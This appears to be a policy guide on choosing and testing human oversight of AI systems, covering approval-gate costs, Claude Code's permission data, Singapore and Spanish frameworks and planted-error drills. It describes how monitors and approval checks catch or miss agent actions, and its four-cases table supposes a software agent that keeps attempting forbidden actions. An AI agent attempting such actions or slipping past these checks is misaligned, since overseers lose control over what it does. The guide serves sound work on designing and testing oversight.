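Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong, so p is 0.002, and each wrong payment costs the company $5,000. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong payments, the gate prevents an average loss of 0.002 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $6 a payment. Each review costs $4, so the company gains an average of $2 a payment. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent, the gate prevents an average loss of $3, and the company loses an average of $1 a payment. The gate breaks even when the reviewer catches 40 per cent.

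Many organisations do not know their d. One of the few large measurements comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the AI developer stopped asking many users of its coding agent to approve each action. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, whereas an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

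The table puts these catch rates into the payment example.

| Who checks | Share caught | Loss prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | about 17% | $1.70 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| Tester after 50 or more requests | about 5% | $0.50 |
| Automated check | 89% | $8.90 |

At $4 a review, none of the human rates would justify the cost. But Anthropic was defending a decision about its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. An accountant who checks 20 invoices a day against real orders would probably do better. The decline over a session is more worrying, because it suggests that adding requests lowers d for every request.

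People may also look harder at some requests than at others. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they are better at spotting dangerous ones, since they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

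The formula needs another term if the reviewer also refuses harmless actions. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1 per cent of good payments and each refusal costs $100 in late fees and apologies, the gate costs about $1 more per payment, which halves the $2 gain.

A company can assess retrospective review in the same way, multiplying the benefit by the share of the loss that it could still recover. Suppose the review costs only $3 because no payment has to wait, and the reviewer again catches 60 per cent of the errors. If the company can recover 90 per cent of a wrong payment, the review saves $5.40, for a net gain of $2.40, slightly more than the gate's. If it can recover only half, the review saves $3 and the net gain is zero. This calculation leaves out the similar mistakes that retrospective review may prevent later, but corrections that people make at a gate may prevent them too.

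### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a rare catastrophe and a frequent small loss the same weight if their average losses are equal. A 1-in-500 chance of losing $5,000 and a 1-in-100-million chance of losing $1 billion both average $10 per action. Most companies could absorb the first loss many times but would not survive the second. An organisation should limit the system to guard against any loss it could not survive, even if the average loss seems too small to justify the cost.

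L also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. If an agent sends a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the hospital may pay little or nothing, while the patient may lose their job. A hospital that counts only its own losses will review too little.

Money is a particularly bad measure for decisions about people's rights. Wrongly refusing a family $200 in benefits counts for much less in the formula than overpaying another family by $5,000, even though the refusal may leave the first family without food. A right to individual consideration, such as the two-person check on biometric matches, doesn't depend on whether it saves money either.

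Accountability raises a similar problem. When an official approves each decision, a family who disagrees with one can turn to someone able to explain and change it. But this only helps if the official can consider the case properly. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. An official with 20 seconds for each application would be blamed for mistakes but could do little to prevent them.

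Where rights require a person to decide, the organisation should therefore still use the formula to find what is wrong with its gate. If d is low, it can give reviewers more time or better information, but it can't use the result to justify removing them.

### Singapore's matrix and its framework for agents

Other selection rules start from the potential harm. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), bases the level of human involvement on the severity and probability of harm. PDPC suggests that an AI could recommend a shop's products without human involvement, because customers can ignore recommendations they don't want. PDPC describes satellite navigation as "human-over-the-loop", because the user supervises and can take over when something unexpected happens.

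The matrix is easy to use and stops companies from spending money on reviewing trivial decisions. Computer Weekly reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix when deploying an AI model against money laundering, and chose human-over-the-loop so that the model could decide on transactions itself.

The matrix covers the formula's p and L but leaves out d. It can show that a decision is dangerous enough to need a person, but not whether a person would help. Knight Capital's trading router could cause severe harm, so the matrix would place it among the cases for close human involvement, but nobody can approve nearly 1,500 trades a second.

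The second edition of Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (PDPC, January 2020) clarified that organisations can also consider the nature and reversibility of harm and whether human involvement is operationally feasible. According to Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the nature of harm means whether it is physical or intangible. But a company can still give feasibility too little weight if it is only one factor among several, so a lack of feasibility should be enough to rule a method out.

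A newer framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers AI agents. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and updated it in May and June. The framework acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can set further limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

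IMDA also adapts the form of approval to the action. A reviewer can accept or refuse access to a database, but may do better to edit a complicated plan. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason. This should raise d because the reviewer has to think, but it also raises c, so it makes sense only for a few requests.

The framework includes an example from Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

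| Share of requests | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The user confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection between systems | An engineer approves the fix |
| 10% | Security changes, new software on live systems | The agent takes no action |

Dayos sensibly matched the oversight to the action instead of choosing one method for the whole agent. But classifying access requests as fully reversible seems too optimistic. If the agent gives an impostor access to a folder, Dayos can withdraw the access but can't undo the disclosure of files the impostor has already read. An audit two weeks later would come much too late to prevent that. The example reports money saved on licences but no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the arrangement prevents harm.

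### Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a selection procedure along with their scale of machine authority. The designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action. The designer first considers how the choice would affect the people involved, for example by increasing their workload or lowering their situation awareness. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of wrong actions would be, and revises the levels accordingly.

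Like the two-stage procedure, this one puts human performance before cost. The main difference is that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens adjust a design repeatedly instead of excluding methods. Their approach is better while engineers can still change the product. An organisation that has bought a finished system often has only a few settings to choose from, and needs to know which to avoid. Their procedure also concerns how a person and a machine divide the work, so an organisation has to check separately whether a remote overseer's communication link is reliable.

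### Do high-risk systems need approval of each action?

AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even if there are many. It discourages correcting actions afterwards because the effect on someone's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. AESIA's guide is not legally binding, and the agency admits that there are often too many actions for a person to approve each one.

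The recommendation works well for one of its two teaching examples, a system that proposes how much aid a family should get. A public official examines the applications one by one and sets the final amount. AESIA notes that these decisions don't need to be immediate. The official can look at a family's economic and social circumstances, and must approve any payment. The approval gate therefore meets the requirements for timing, understanding and control.

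Even here, an official who reviews each proposal before approving it can't catch everything. If the system gives single parents slightly less than it should, each proposal may still look reasonable on its own. AESIA wants officials to see whether the system treats similar families alike, which requires someone to compare many cases. An agency might also treat refusals and full awards differently. Waiting for approval delays aid that a family clearly qualifies for, so the agency could pay full awards immediately and review a sample. But a family that gets too much may later have to pay it back, so overpayments would need to be rare.

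In AESIA's other example, the insulin pump, a doctor could approve a few doses a day. But some pumps use a glucose sensor to adjust the insulin automatically every few minutes. If each pump did so every five minutes, a doctor with 40 patients would have to approve an adjustment every 7.5 seconds, day and night. If the doctor fell behind, patients would go without insulin or get doses based on old readings.

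AESIA gives the danger to the patient's health as the reason for requiring approval, but for these pumps that danger is a reason against it. The hospital would have to rely on dose limits, alerts and review at check-ups, and require approval only for unusual doses. AESIA's example includes some of these measures, since staff monitor the patient's readings and handle alerts as well as validating doses. AESIA also says that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding the checks on it have to be, so the hospital would need stronger evidence from testing before it let the pump adjust itself.

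AESIA's advice is a reasonable starting point for decisions that can wait. It is too broad as a rule for high-risk systems, because a system's risk doesn't determine how much time a person has to approve its actions.

### Four cases

The table shows both stages applied to four systems. The last column gives a change in conditions that should lead the organisation to switch methods.

| System | Ruled out in the first stage | Favoured in the second stage | When to switch |
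|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit awards | Later review alone, because a family may lose its home before anyone corrects a refusal; alerts alone, because a wrong amount may look normal | Approval by an official, with regular comparison of similar families | If applications surge, add officials or postpone less urgent cases |
| Self-adjusting insulin pump | Approval of every adjustment; one nurse watching 40 patients | Dose limits and alerts, with approval for unusual doses | If the glucose sensor fails, return to a background rate that the doctor approved |
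| Driverless taxi with remote help | Approval of every manoeuvre; remote supervision of a moving car | Limits on where the car may drive, and remote help once it has stopped safely | If a power cut affects the city, withdraw cars before requests pile up |
| Software agent with access to live systems | Live supervision of instant actions; later review alone for irreversible ones | Restricted permissions, approval for irreversible actions and review of the rest | If the agent keeps attempting forbidden actions, suspend it or require approval for everything |

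In the second stage, the taxi company also has to choose between a remote assistant and a roadside crew, both of which can help a stopped car. The assistant is quicker and can help many more cars in a day, so the company would use one for most requests. But the crew can reach a car that has lost its mobile signal. A comparison of average costs would favor cutting the crew, although the crew may be the only help that works in an emergency.

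For the software agent, most of the saving comes from requiring approval for fewer actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models take as agents are irreversible. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, eight of them irreversible. As before, one in 500 actions is harmful, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones, and each review costs $4. An irreversible mistake costs $5,000 and a reversible one $50.

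| What the reviewer approves | Loss prevented per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | about $108 | $4,000 |
| The 8 irreversible actions | $48 | $32 |

The real difference would probably be larger, since a reviewer with eight requests a day will catch more than a reviewer with a thousand. But the 0.8 per cent is an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude, which judged each action in isolation, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering. An agent that writes to customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible, and this is easy to get wrong, as Dayos's access requests show.

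### Combining methods and changing them

A second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check caught 937 of the 1,053, and the testers refused only six of those it had allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89 per cent to just under 90, which is worth about 6 cents an action in the payment example.

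A person adds more when they have information the software lacks. Someone who remembers that a supplier closed last month can stop a payment that an automated check would pass. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Limits can also make approval easier. IMDA describes an agent at the data company Terminal 3 that runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources authorises which records the agent can use and the most it can pay in total, calculated from base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so they are harder to exceed than limits set by an instruction to the agent. The head of human resources makes one considered approval a month instead of one for every employee. However, a wrong payment within the margin would still go through, so Terminal 3 also records each step for later investigation.

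Software can switch oversight methods when conditions change. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets users give lasting approval to routine commands, but it asks again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles an approved one. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval of each action after the automated check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Both tools therefore send the user more requests when something may be wrong.

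A switch can send people a lot of work when they are least ready for it. Someone who hasn't looked at the agent for two hours may suddenly have to approve its actions without knowing what it has done. A rule for switching should therefore also go through the first stage. If the person couldn't understand the requests in time, the agent should stop instead.

### How users move between approving and interrupting

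People also change their method of oversight without anyone telling them to. Anthropic found in its study, from February 2026, that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5 per cent of its turns to about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

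Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight but have moved from approving actions to watching and intervening. This is plausible, since someone who approves each step can refuse it and rarely needs to interrupt. The Decoder was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The study can't show how many of those turns they watched.

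Interrupting an agent also isn't necessarily oversight. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study doesn't measure whether their sessions caused less harm.

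The agent can also start the exchange, which is a form of alert-triggered intervention. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects that it might make a mistake, but the user gets no alert when the agent is confident and wrong.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws requiring approval of every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and most of its evidence about experienced users comes from programming, where people can run tests and undo changes. Anthropic acknowledges that the move away from approval may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Its findings therefore provide little evidence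 about officials who decide on families' benefits.

They are more relevant to a company that requires its programmers to approve every action. Anthropic later found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. If a company insists on approval for every harmless action, its staff may turn off approval for the dangerous ones too. It would do better to require approval only for the few actions that need it and prevent users from switching that requirement off.

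## How can an organisation test whether its choice works?

An organisation chooses an oversight method based on estimates. The hospital assumed that its overseer would need 15 seconds to understand an alert and that the cart would stop in 4 seconds. It can measure both times to find any errors before they cause an accident.

| Factor | What to measure | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | The slowest response | Send alerts at unannounced times, including nights and shift changes |
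| Understanding | The share of planted errors that overseers catch | Mix faulty trips into recordings of normal ones |
| Link | What the system does without contact | Cut the cart's connection while it moves through a closed corridor |
| Stopping | The time from the stop command to a safe state | Press stop when the cart is fully loaded and at top speed |
| Reversal | The share of attempted reversals that succeed | Restore files that an AI agent has deleted from a copy of the company's records |

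Drills should be unannounced because an overseer who expects an alert will already be watching the screen. Even then, a later response could be slower than the slowest one in the drills. After 20 drills, the chance that the next response will be slower than all of them is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, if conditions stay the same. The hospital should count an unanswered alert as a failure and have a second person watch the real carts during a drill.

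Testers should cut each direction of the link separately, since either can fail alone. When the connection returns, they should check that the cart ignores outdated commands. To test reversals, they can use a copy of the records to see whether the software can restore a file, but the company can only learn from its real cancellations whether a supplier will agree to cancel an order.

### Planting errors

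AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. In the insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one.

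AESIA wants this mode used only in test environments, with realistic data and cases, because using it on live cases could cause a real error. A doctor who missed a planted dose for a real patient would have approved a harmful injection. But a test environment can distort the result in either direction, because doctors who know it is a test may look harder than usual, or take less care because no patient is at risk.

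Threat Image Projection tests security screeners with planted errors during live work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, describes the technique in its TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. Missing a fictional threat does no harm because it exists only in the image.

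A company could copy this if an approved error can't take effect. For example, it could have its bank block all payments to an invented supplier's account, test the block, and then insert an invoice from that supplier. Planting false doses for real patients would be too dangerous even with a block, because a doctor might spend time correcting the false dose while the patient waited for the real one.

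Testers should mix planted errors with correct outputs and count the correct outputs the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. They should also use the screen the reviewer sees at work, because testing the recommendations alone would miss the effect of any explanations shown with them. TechDispatch cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to follow.

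### What a perfect score can show

Suppose an overseer catches all of 20 planted errors. If the overseer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − *m*)²⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce it 5 per cent of the time is

*m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14*

The organisation can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the overseer misses no more than about 14 per cent of such errors. In the earlier example, a reviewer received one harmful request every five days on average. A reviewer with a perfect test score could still miss 14 per cent of those requests, which would let one through about every 36 days.

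| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the overseer misses one of the 20 errors, the upper bound rises to about 22 per cent. Pooling results can also hide a weak overseer. If four people are each tested on five errors and catch them all, the team scores 20 out of 20, but any one of them could still be missing up to 45 per cent of errors.

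The calculation assumes that the planted errors are independent and resemble the real ones. For example, testing a reviewer with twenty invoices that each have an extra zero provides no evidence about whether the reviewer would notice a fraudulent supplier.

Retrospective review has a similar problem if reviewers check only a sample. When one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a wrong one. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. TechDispatch recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people. It also warns that someone whose case isn't sampled may never find out about an error.

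### Deciding what counts as an error

Testers can plant a wrong invoice because they know the right amount, but many decisions about people have no known right answer. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI system that watches recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. The system may rate some applicants or groups below their actual suitability. The company can later measure how well the people it hired perform, but it can't find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

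Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that an overseer who protects applicants' rights has to apply EU non-discrimination law, not just the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Courts have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics to identify discrimination. This makes it hard to determine whether automation bias has distorted an overseer's decision.

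A company can still test clear cases. It could give an overseer two applications that are identical except for the applicant's nationality and the score, and see whether the overseer objects. This tests whether the overseer notices one kind of discrimination. For other cases, someone has to decide what standard the overseer should apply before anyone can measure a miss rate.

### Checklists and experiments

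*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

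Checklists are quick and cheap, but an organisation can tick every item without its overseers preventing any harm. It is also hard to know when a list is complete, because it could include items such as particular skills or a maximum shift length, and each item could be more or less specific.

Experiments provide direct evidence but require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to another workplace, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. They propose this in a position paper and don't test whether it would work.

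Small businesses may find even this too expensive. They could start by rewriting checklist items as measurements. "There is a stop button" would become "in the last five unannounced drills, the overseer stopped the system within 30 seconds". Five drills are weak evidence by the arithmetic above, but they could reveal that the button doesn't work or that nobody knows where it is.

The organisation should write down its pass mark before testing. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

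### Does oversight work in use?

Governments have often required human oversight without this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, of which 23 were laws or proposed laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment tool used in the United States in criminal justice and in screening families for child neglect and abuse. Green compared the oversight they call for with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably provide it.

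Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

The review covers human judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so it is evidence about approval gates and similar arrangements. It provides little evidence about limits set in advance or audits of many decisions. Green also did not test the 41 policies in operation, so the conclusion depends on how well existing research, some of it from laboratories, applies to officials at work.

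The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested one of overseers' most common tasks, preventing discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

They first recruited 528 other people as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money, to represent a loan. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

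Each professional then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, 460 of them with no AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

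The participants had a reason to accept discriminatory advice, because they earned more if their chosen applicant did well at the sums or repaid more money, and nothing extra for being fair. That limits what the experiment shows about people whose main task is to prevent discrimination. But real companies also reward results, and in follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

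An organisation can use this design by giving its overseers both sound and deliberately flawed advice, then comparing how often they accept each. The overall rate of agreement is much less informative. TechDispatch reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. This could mean that the system was usually right or that officers rarely questioned it. If officers also accepted flawed advice 95 per cent of the time, the second explanation would be much more likely.

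### What happens to overseers over three months

A single test can't show whether overseers will stay attentive. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each tutor wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far more than the tutors could have watched live.

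Tutors described the work as repetitive and did not know whether their feedback changed anything. In week 9, the researchers made six changes, including a filter for choosing which conversations to review, a page for sharing them with other tutors, and a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page but were still unsure whether their work mattered, because their feedback had changed the assistant only once.

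Some tutors also gave contradictory feedback. One realised they had called something a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show people where they disagree, but someone in charge still has to decide how the assistant should behave.

The study measured the quality of the work, not how many errors the tutors caught. It had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks. It is therefore weak evidence about which interface prevents harm, but it gives a good reason to repeat planted-error tests after a few months, when the novelty has worn off. Organisations should also tell overseers what effect their corrections had.

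### Overseers who only take the blame

Critics object that many organisations appoint an overseer mainly to have someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. Green also warns that human oversight lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility for an algorithm's harm onto junior staff.

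The objection is true of some real systems. TechDispatch describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it but had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

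TechDispatch sets out what an organisation has to provide before it can expect an overseer to prevent harm:

- stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours;
- enough time to review each decision;
- freedom to override the system without fear of punishment;
- training that includes examples of the system's failures.

An organisation can check most of these. It can compare the time reviewers have with the time they needed to catch planted errors, and ask employees whether anyone has suffered for overriding the system. An outside auditor should ask them too, because employees may not tell their manager that they are afraid to disagree.

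TechDispatch recommends that organisations look for the root cause of an incident instead of a scapegoat. If an overseer misses one of many simultaneous alerts, investigators should ask why the system sent so many at once, as well as why the overseer failed to react. Test records can help identify the cause. If a company's own drills showed that overseers needed a minute to react and the system gave them 20 seconds, responsibility lies with the managers who kept using the system.

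These conditions answer the objection only if managers act on the results. A company could test honestly, find that its overseer can't prevent harm, and ignore the finding. Green's proposal for public approval would make it harder for government agencies to do this, but private companies would need an auditor or regulator with similar power. TechDispatch adds that some systems are so flawed, or conflict so clearly with people's rights, that organisations should not use them no matter how much oversight there is.

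### When to reopen the choice

A successful test result applies only to the system and staff tested. AESIA asks organisations to pay special attention when a provider introduces new data or a new model. In its insulin pump example, the system might start to cover new illnesses or change when it gives doses. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has established how often to repeat empirical tests, including after updates or staff changes. The table lists suggested triggers for a new test.

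| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or new data | Overseers know what its errors look like | Planted errors of new kinds, and the stop command |
| More volume | Someone is free to respond | Unannounced drills at the busiest time |
| Wider permissions | People can undo the system's actions | Reversals, and the choice of method for each new action |
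| Fewer staff | Someone covers for an absent overseer | Drills with the smallest team |
| A near miss | The safeguard that failed is reliable | The step that failed, under the same conditions |

Small changes can add up even if no single one seems to justify a new test, as may happen when a company gives its agent access to one more supplier each month. The company can set an expiry date for its test results, such as six months after the last test, and name someone who can suspend the agent if the next test is late. Its contract with the provider should require notice of model updates, since the provider may change a model on its own servers without the company doing anything.

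Near misses are easy to mistake for successes. Suppose an employee happens to notice a wrong payment an hour after the reviewer approved it, and cancels it in time. The company has lost nothing, but its approval gate has failed. The company will hear about such cases only if employees can report them without getting themselves or the reviewer into trouble.
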